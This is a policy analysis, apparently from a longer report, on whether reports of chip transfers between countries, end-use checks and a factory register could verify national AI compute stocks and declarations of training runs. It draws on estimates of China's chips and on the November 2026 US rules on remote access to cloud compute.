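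Both sides can also report the same false end user. Suppose a trading company in country B orders 2,000 chips and tells the American seller that they are for a university's weather forecasts. The seller names the university on its export report. When the chips arrive, B's customs officers copy the university's name from the invoice. Every field in the two reports matches, even though the company then delivers the chips to a weapons laboratory.

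The two reports are less independent than they look, because much of the information in both may come from the same documents, which the companies wrote. The importing country's customs officers can check a quantity by opening the boxes and counting, but at the airport they have little except the paperwork to identify the end user. Two governments that agree about an end user may therefore be relying on the same source.

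### The monthly reports to BIS

American companies now have to file chip reports that contain many of the necessary fields. Under the US rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts chips for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that the reports are filed. The requirements are in the new Section 743.10 of the export regulations. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists the following fields:

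| Field | Use in matching reports between countries |
|---|---|
| Transaction parties and their ultimate parents | Lets the importing government find the company in its own records and see who controls it |
| Ultimate destination and any additional end users | Shows which country should have a matching import, and where to check |
| Export-control code, down to the paragraph | Separates chips from computers that contain them |
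| Product name and SKU (the seller's product code) | Identifies the model |
| TPP | Allows a comparison of computing capacity as well as numbers |
| Quantity | Gives the number to compare, if both sides count the same unit |
| Transaction date | Places the shipment in a time window |

Product codes and TPP would be particularly useful. If Malaysia recorded 100 servers and the American report listed 800 chips, an official could look up the product code, see that each server held eight chips, and resolve the discrepancy without contacting anyone.

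The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, far sooner than the yearly reports on arms and traded chemicals or the quarterly ones on nuclear exports. This may be too soon for the figures to be accurate. A company that ships chips on Monday 30 November has to report them on Tuesday 1 December, before many of them could reach the buyer. An international version might need a second report for corrections.

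The National Law Review's list does not include serial numbers, a shipment number or a date of arrival. Without serial numbers, officials can compare only the quantities of each product, and they have no record for tracing an individual chip that later leaves Malaysia. Companies could probably supply serial numbers easily, since they need them for warranties.

The reports also cover only American-owned buyers in five countries, who are probably not the buyers that most concern the US government. Other buyers in those countries need a licence, so BIS should have records of them too, but in a different form. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule created a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with its own exception. BIS would have to combine all these records before it could give another government a complete list of chip exports.

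The biggest omission is a report from the importing country. Under Section 743.10, companies report to BIS what they sent, but no rule requires the Malaysian government to tell BIS what arrived. Malaysia's planned disclosure law could provide something close to this if the two governments agreed to share their totals, but any difference between the totals would be hard to explain without models and serial numbers.

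Using company reports internationally has a precedent in older sections of the same American regulations, which require exporters to report certain goods for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, and for the United Nations. But the section on Wassenaar's dual-use goods does not require reports of re-exports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip register with the same omission would not record country B's re-export of the 3,000 chips to C.

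### Checking the chips themselves

BIS can carry out an end-use check, sending officials to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. A check before the export can show that the buyer exists and has somewhere to install 2,000 chips, while a visit after delivery can establish whether the chips arrived. In the example of the false end user, a visit to the university would quickly reveal that it had no such computer, which comparing the two reports could not do.

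Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip if they had a list of serial numbers. Suppose a data centre should contain 10,000 chips and 800 are missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 92 per cent, so the chance that 36 such chips are all present is

0.92^36 ≈ 5%.

Inspectors who asked to see 36 randomly chosen chips would therefore have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that some were missing. If only 100 chips were missing, they would need to ask for just under 300 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that the operator can't guess which chips the inspectors will choose, or borrow replacements and change the labels in time. Newer chips that can sign evidence of their identity would make it harder to pass off relabelled replacements.

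But BIS can't visit many of the buyers. Avellar writes that in July 2026 it was struggling to carry out its existing checks because its budget was relatively small and its technology was outdated. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar doesn't expect this to be enough even if Congress agrees, and the money would have to cover all of BIS's work, not only AI chips. She recommends reserving site visits for high-risk exports. Private auditors could take on some of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

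An international agreement would also have to settle who may carry out the checks. A government that accepts only transfer reporting has refused to let foreigners into its data centres, so it could block the last step of the matching procedure whenever the documents disagreed. As a compromise, officials could count chips at the airport or port of entry, where the importing country's customs officers already have the right to open boxes. Officials from the exporting country could watch, or both sides could check serial numbers against the export report before releasing the shipment. This would settle most disputes about quantities without anyone entering a data centre. It would not expose the trading company in country B, because its chips would pass the count at the airport before going to the weapons laboratory.

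## What do transfer records reveal about a country's total compute and its use?

Officials can count the chips in one shipment at an airport, but to test a declaration of use they would also have to work out how many chips the country holds in total and how large a training run those chips could have carried out. Transfer records give a good national total only if the country makes few chips itself. Even a perfect total can show whether a declaration is true only if the country has too few chips for a large training run.

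### The stock balance

A country's stock of chips works much like a bank balance:

closing stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements

Retirements are chips that have broken down or that their owners have scrapped. Suppose analysts make these estimates for an invented country, in thousands of chips:

| Term | Estimate | Margin of error | Margin squared |
|---|---|---|---|
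| Opening stock | 200 | ±20 | 400 |
| Imports | +100 | ±2 | 4 |
| Domestic production | +150 | ±45 | 2,025 |
| Exports | −10 | ±1 | 1 |
| Retirements | −20 | ±5 | 25 |
| Closing stock | 420 | ±50 | 2,455 |

The five margins add up to 73, but the analysts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on all five. If the errors are independent, the combined margin is usually calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which is √2,455 ≈ 50.

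Squaring gives most of the weight to the largest margin. If every government filed perfect transfer reports, the margins on imports and exports would fall to zero, but the sum of the squares would drop only from 2,455 to 2,450. The margin on the closing stock would shrink by about 50 chips out of 50,000. Perfect production figures would shrink it to about 21,000 chips.

The margin also grows over time, because each year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. After five years of these estimates, the analysts would put the stock at 1.3 million chips, give or take about 100,000. That assumes they overestimate production in some years and underestimate it in others. If they made the same mistake about the factories every year, the margin would be about 225,000.

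Unreported imports can only make the estimate too low, unlike the typing mistakes and late shipments covered by the ±2 margin, which can push it up or down. If smugglers brought in 30,000 chips, the true stock would be 450,000, and further work on the existing reports would not bring the estimate closer to it. False retirements also make the estimate too low, since a state could report scrapping 20,000 old chips but keep using them.

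### Applying the balance to China

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts such a balance. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. It gives its estimates as 90 per cent confidence ranges.

| Source of the chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
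| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

These add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but those should be counted in the countries where they are located.

The estimate for legal imports has the narrowest range, about 175,000 wide, compared with 540,000 for Chinese-made chips and more than a million for smuggled ones. ChinaTalk is most confident in the import estimate because the foreign suppliers are public companies whose filings show most of what they sold to China. Transfer reports would therefore improve the part of the balance that outsiders already know best.

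A second ChinaTalk analyst made an independent estimate from demand instead, by working out how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten of the truth.

A Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment on the article, seems to have put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, where a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. If the figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s, less than the estimate for Chinese-made chips alone. If an agreement didn't specify the number format, a state could halve its apparent stock without declaring anything false.

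Opening stocks are poorly documented too. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI computing as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China reveals little about the rest.

Customs data can have large gaps even in an open economy. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, which together with domestic production accounted for about half of the chips it consumed. These figures cover all semiconductors, and many of the chips missing from the data presumably arrived inside phones, cars and servers. A register of AI chips that left out those inside imported servers would have a much wider margin on imports than the ±2 in the example.

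Analysts who use customs data therefore have to add other evidence. *AI chips*, the hardware page of the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share includes chips that China made itself, so it could not have been estimated from customs records alone.

### How many AI chips China makes

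Most estimates of Chinese production focus on Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend. The research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder, estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of them in 2024 and projects 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI, in a report on Huawei's prospects, gives 800,000 for 2025 and a median of 1.5 million for 2026. It converts the 2026 figure to 880,000 H100-equivalents.

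Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who expected up to 1 million dies in 2025 and about 1.6 million in 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's 910C and 950 chips each contain two main dies. If all the 2026 dies went into such chips, they would make 800,000 chips, roughly half of Epoch AI's figure. Mistaking dies for chips would therefore double the production term in the balance.

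Estimates also differ for less obvious reasons. After the United States opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that the new rule could allow up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. That implies Chinese output equal to about 250,000 H200s, which have the same peak rate as H100s. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is three and a half times as high. Part of the gap may come from the 750,000 chips with cheaper memory that make up half of Epoch AI's total. Even so, the 30 per cent margin on production in the invented example looks, if anything, too small.

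Epoch AI arrived at its 2026 figure by asking how much memory Huawei could obtain. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply in China, so the number of finished chips depends on it:

| Source of the memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025 | 430,000 |
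| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, so transfer reports could help to estimate domestic production if they covered components. Reports that covered dies would help in the same way. According to The Decoder, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC made in Taiwan. From an accurate record of 2.9 million dies, other governments could have calculated that Huawei could make at most 1.45 million two-die chips with them.

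This method will become less useful as China replaces foreign components. Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish its foreign stockpile in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have more than enough capacity to make the dies. Once Chinese factories also supply the memory, the components will be as hard to trace through transfer records as the finished chips.

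Huawei's AI chips rarely leave China. Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, said it had no plans to export them on a large scale because it could not meet demand at home, according to the Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. According to Epoch AI's introduction to its data on chip owners, by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the leading source of AI computing power in China. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end market this year.

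Reports of legal transfers would still have been useful in 2026, when outsiders were unsure whether China was importing a million H200s or none. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could purchase just under a million under the new rule. But AI Central reports that in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. In August, TrendForce still considered successful shipments highly uncertain. Monthly transfer reports would have shown how many of the chips allowed under the export rules actually arrived.

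### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the hardest imports to estimate because everyone involved has a reason to hide them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways.

One calculation by Epoch AI starts with chips that reportedly left legitimate supply chains, according to indictments and news investigations. These cases came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the figure to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of cases had come to light, with a median of 25 per cent.

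That assumption greatly affects the estimate. If 200,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI chose the median partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable with chip smuggling.

The other calculation starts with sales inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles in a year. It follows a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable.

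| Estimate | What it covers | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this confirms less than it seems to because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point, and the CNAS model strongly influenced Epoch AI's calculation of sales. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors made their allegations about Supermicro servers.

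Transfer records can show who last received some missing chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. This comparison covers only one company and leaves about 50,000 GPUs unexplained. The gap does not prove that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Finding the gap required both import records and an on-site count.

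Tracing individual shipments finds much less compute. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 to 500 H100s at the prices in Epoch AI's cases. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate.

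Governments could also compare the sum of all national stocks with total world production. A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China would still be in Malaysia's balance, so the world total would be right even though both national figures were wrong. If Malaysia counted its chips and corrected its figure, the declared stocks would no longer add up to the world total. But a shortfall of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so it would be hard to notice unless every country's figures were more accurate than that.

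### How long the chips last

Errors in estimating how many chips have been retired matter little at present because most of the world's AI computing capacity is new. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips from the latest year would make up 60 per cent of all the capacity ever sold, and those from the last four years 97 per cent. An analyst who wrongly assumed that every chip more than four years old still worked would then overestimate capacity by at most 3 per cent.

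Existing estimates rely on assumptions about how many chips still exist. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022 because chips sold since then should make up the great majority of those still in existence. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out.

The approach will work less well if the market grows more slowly. With growth of 20 per cent a year, chips more than four years old would provide almost half of all the capacity ever sold, and analysts would need to know how many were still running. Knowing when data centres removed them would not be enough. Tang and Tran write that American data centres are already decommissioning H200s, which other companies may well want to buy. A state that claims a chip has been retired should therefore show that it was destroyed.

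### A register that begins at the factory

The obvious way to reduce uncertainty in the production term is to count chips at the factories. Scher and Thiergart propose first locating chips, either through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then tracking them. Few factories can make AI chips, and inspectors monitoring them would know how many chips existed even if they missed some small data centres.

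A register could work as follows:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number that is hard to remove and enters it in the register with the model and the TPP.
2. When somebody sells the chip, the seller reports the sale and the buyer confirms it.
3. When the chip crosses a border, the register moves it from one national stock to another.
4. When the chip fails, the owner reports it and keeps the remains until an inspector has seen them.

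Suppose this cut the margin on production in the invented country from 45,000 chips to 2,000. The margin on the closing stock would fall from about 50,000 to 21,000, and nearly all of the rest would come from the opening stock. If a one-off census then cut the margin on the opening stock to 4,000, the margin on the closing stock would fall to about 7,000.

Even if governments refused a census of existing chips, a register of new ones could come to cover most computing capacity. If the capacity of new chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, registered chips would provide about 60 per cent of all capacity after one year and 94 per cent after three. This is a good reason to start a register early, even if records of older chips are poor.

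But such a factory register goes well beyond transfer reporting. For example, it would include the Ascend chips in Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which would not appear in any report of finished chips crossing a border. China would have to disclose its national production, as arms importers have been asking arms producers to do since 1991.

Other governments would also need to check the factory's own count. A production line always makes some dies that don't work, so a manufacturer could hide good ones by exaggerating the failures. If a plant made 1 million dies and reported that 40 per cent failed when only 30 per cent did, it would have 100,000 working dies that weren't in the register, enough for 50,000 two-die chips. To catch this, inspectors would need to see the test results or the rejected dies. They would then learn how well China's most advanced manufacturing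 process works, which China would be reluctant to show a rival.

A narrower version of the register would cover only chips made by TSMC and other factories outside China, so China would not have to open its own factories to inspection. It would still cover nearly all the chips in a country like Malaysia, which has to import them, but it would miss everything that SMIC makes. The register would have to track chips from the die stage and identify the real customer, because dies made by TSMC have ended up in Huawei's chips.

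### From chips to the largest possible training run

A stock of chips limits how much a country can compute:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the H100's rate for 16-bit numbers, and achieves 40 per cent of it. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. If the agreed limit is 10^26 operations, ten times the one in the earlier examples, a run of that size needs

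10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With a whole year available, about 8,000 would be enough.

A small stock of chips can therefore confirm a declaration that nobody in the country carried out such a run that year. To be safe, a verifier should assume that the chips run at their full peak, which no real training run achieves. Even then, the run would need nearly 3,200 chips for a year. If a country makes no chips and transfer records show that it has 2,000, it would have too few for the run even if smugglers had brought in another 1,000. With 5,000 chips, the declaration is less certain, because the run would fit into a year if the engineers reached 64 per cent of the peak.

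The dates in transfer reports can also help a verifier work out how much computing a country could have done. Suppose a country has 4,000 chips all year and receives another 8,000 on 1 October. The new chips were there for only a quarter of the year, so all the chips together could do no more work than 6,000 could in a full year. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is too little for the forbidden run, even though the year-end total of 12,000 chips looks like enough. The verifier would have to repeat the calculation for any period that ran into the following year, when all 12,000 chips would be available from the start.

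Another advantage of a ceiling based on the national stock of chips is that splitting a job between clusters in the same country doesn't affect it, because every chip in the country counts towards it. Tang and Tran report concerns among experts that a cloud customer could split a job across about ten clusters, each too small to attract attention. To catch this with a threshold for each cluster, regulators might have to set the threshold ten times lower.

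Because the United States and China have received about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, many other countries probably have so few chips that a ceiling could confirm their declarations. Other governments worry least about these declarations.

China's ceiling is too high to show whether it carried out the run. A 90-day run would need 32,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's balance and about 7 per cent of the legal imports alone. China would have had enough chips even if its true stock were half or twice the estimate, so better transfer reports, or even a perfect factory register, would not show whether the run took place.

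### Precision, algorithms and serving

The ceiling also depends on the number format. If developers trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, they would need 4,000 H100s instead of 8,000 to reach 10^26 operations in a year. Epoch AI gives a peak of 13.5 × 10^15 4-bit operations a second for Nvidia's newer B300. If developers could do the whole run in that format at 40 per cent utilisation, fewer than 600 B300s would be enough.

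Declaring the stock in TPP would not solve this by itself, because an H100 has about the same TPP with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The agreement could instead weight the operations in a training run by their bit length, as TPP does for chips. A limit of 10^26 16-bit operations would then equal a limit of 2 × 10^26 8-bit operations, so a developer could no longer reach the limit with half as many chips by switching to 8-bit numbers.

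Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the main difficulties for verification, because developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and 1,000 of the same chips could train it in a year. A country with 2,000 chips could then truthfully declare that it had kept to the limit, yet have a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent. Governments would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would leave fewer countries with chip stocks small enough to confirm their declarations.

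However, Chinese chips may be less useful for training than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If Ascend chips achieved only 25 per cent utilisation, a year-long run would need about 13,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, instead of 8,000. A cautious verifier would still assume the higher utilisation behind the 8,000 figure, since the software may improve and setting the upper limit on the country's compute too low would give false reassurance.

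Chips serving a finished model to customers can't be used for training at the same time. If a country with 20,000 chips says it uses 70 per cent of them for serving, the remaining 6,000 would be too few for the year-long run at 40 per cent utilisation. But only deployment records could support the 70 per cent figure, and the operator could move chips from serving to training within days. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't help much either, because, as Epoch AI notes in its ownership data, most leading AI developers train on chips that belong to someone else.

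The ceiling is also a poor guide to how many users a country's chips can serve, because serving depends heavily on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. China legally imported about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips, which have low arithmetic performance but fast memory. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving models. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. To limit how many AI agents a country could run at once, governments would need transfer reports that include each chip's memory capacity and bandwidth as well as its TPP.

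## What happens when compute is rented across a border?

Companies in a country with too few chips for a large training run may still carry one out by renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents outside China, more than a third of all the compute it attributes to them. Transfer reports would list those chips under the countries that imported them.

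Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents 1,500 H100s in a Malaysian data centre for four months. At 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in that time. The company sends its code and training data over an encrypted connection and downloads the finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under three minutes. The company could also leave the model in Malaysia and serve its customers from there.

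It is hard to say what kind of agreement should cover cross-border rentals. Computing capacity has in effect crossed the border, so a government that worries about a rival's chip imports has the same reason to worry about its rentals. But a rental involves no shipment for customs officers to count. The Malaysian operator holds the bills and job records, and governments that prefer to report only transfers do so largely to keep such records closed to inspection.

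For years, the United States treated renting out compute as a service that its export controls did not cover. In November 2026, it extended the controls to many such rentals.

### How the US position changed

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

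This became more important once the United States restricted chip sales to China. In October 2023 BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

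In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage and networks, should verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. CTA (2024), an American technology trade association, objected that the definition of these services was so broad that it included free trials and services the rules were not meant for. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company that rented out its own machines, because it applied only to American providers.

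BIS asked for information about remote users in its January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, which made some sales to China possible. A company that wants case-by-case review of such an export must give BIS a list of the customers expected to rent the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). The list covers customers in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, and customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in any of these places. The applicant must also describe how the buyer will screen its customers and confirm that no military user will get remote access. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give an undisclosed user the weights (parameters) of a model trained on them without permission from BIS.

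These are effectively declarations of use, and the exporter gets most of the information from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification but does not say how. The list names intended customers before any chip arrives, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, although BIS could presumably add one as a licence condition. The requirement also applies only to chips sold to users in China or Macau, so it does not cover the Shenzhen company that rents compute in Malaysia.

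Congress considered a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would extend the main export-control law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to remote access through cloud computing. BIS had argued for the bill but issued its own rule without waiting for it to pass. The bill received some support from both parties but, WilmerHale reports, has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

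### Who needs a licence under Section 744.24

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", so it already applies even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "AI". BIS explains that an executive order changed the term, so the rule is not limited to a new, more powerful class of systems.

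The main provision on renting is the new Section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, North Korea and Cambodia among them. BIS reviews applications case by case.

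The National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. The threshold is low by earlier American standards. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s and their cooling need only about 1.2 megawatts.

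Even so, a company could stay below 12 million TPP and still train a large model. At 40 per cent utilisation, that much capacity performs 10^25 8-bit operations in a little over six months. The threshold limits how many chips a company can use at once in one place, so it slows a large training run but does not prevent it.

The table applies this section to some invented arrangements. All of them use H100s, and the data centres are in Southeast Asia in every row except the last.

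| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Covered by Section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company rents 700 chips in one data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| It rents 400 chips in each of two data centres that share work over a network | 12.7 million | Yes |
| It rents 400 chips in each of two data centres with no such link | 6.3 million each | No |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 chips | 15.8 million | Yes |
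| An independent Singapore start-up rents 1,000 chips to train a model for it | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies rent 500 chips each in the same data centre | 7.9 million each | Unclear |
| A Chinese retailer rents 1,000 chips only to recommend products | 15.8 million | No, if the supplier reports this to BIS |
| A Shenzhen company rents 1,000 chips in Texas | 15.8 million | No |

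The second and third rows depend on the definition of "linked data centers", which are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. This definition stops an operator from dividing one large cluster into small ones on paper. A customer could still rent from several unconnected operators, though training one model across them would be awkward.

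The section covers the start-up in the fifth row because it applies to compute provided "to or for" a listed company. According to the rule's preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, this includes compute from a data centre whose customer trains models for such a company, helps train them or only provides it with models. The sixth row is uncertain because Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds no clear answer in the rule on whether operators must add separate customers together.

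In the last row, the chips are in an American data centre and have never left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the section does not apply to them. That makes sense for a rule based on exports, but an international agreement on rentals would have to treat data centres in Texas and Malaysia alike, and Malaysia could fairly object to one that exposed only its own customers.

### What a data centre has to tell its suppliers

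BIS has no direct access to a Malaysian operator's records, so it relies on the companies that sell chips to the operator. A supplier that wants to show it did not know about a restricted use has to find out from the data centre how it screens its customers. The screening should establish whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The National Law Review explains that BIS expects the supplier to keep these records and be able to hand them over.

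If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS treats this as a warning sign. The supplier is then presumed to have "knowledge" of the restricted use and cannot ship without a licence unless it first resolves the doubt. An operator therefore gains nothing by staying ignorant of its customers or promising them secrecy, because suppliers would have good reason to stop selling to it.

The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian operator buys 1,500 chips for local banks and rents them to the Shenzhen company a year later, BIS regards the change of end use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers who ship without a licence may also have to warn buyers about this duty, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

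Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to listed companies before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The rule does not define "significant volume", though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold.

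The exclusion for recommender systems is the part most relevant to a compute-use declaration. BIS exempts compute that a data centre provides only for tools that rank, filter or suggest products or content and do not generate new content, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The need for a licence can therefore depend entirely on what the chips are used for. BIS receives a report that the use is exempt, but checking that report would require the data centre's job records or access to its machines.

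### Objections to the rule

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has legal authority for everything in the rule. The 2018 law authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out a computer has traditionally counted as a service. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that it once thought it needed a new law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain the chips themselves. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), adds that the aim is to stop companies from getting around those restrictions through data centres in third countries. The legal argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where a supplier is exporting a chip. It is weaker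 for an operator that keeps serving an existing customer after the rule takes effect, because neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition a licence for such an operator would lift.

The press release also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that parts of the US government disagreed about issuing the rule.

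BIS's statements about past deployments give companies a more immediate reason to worry. According to the preamble, the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China was never limited to chips that the entity received. BIS says it also applied when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its total compute, and it advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

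BIS could argue in its defence that its 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service of providing capacity, while the 2023 control concerned the shipment of chips. A seller could therefore have broken the 2023 control even if the data centre's service was not subject to the rules. But if BIS believed this in 2023, it could have told companies before they built data centres for Chinese customers. Three years later, its reading has surprised operators who thought they had found a legal way to do business.

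Operators also have to check both the old and new tests, because they can give opposite results. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s is its main user, so on BIS's reading the 2023 control applies, but those chips total 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold. If the company instead rents 10,000 chips out of 100,000, it is far above the new threshold but uses only a tenth of the chips, well under half.

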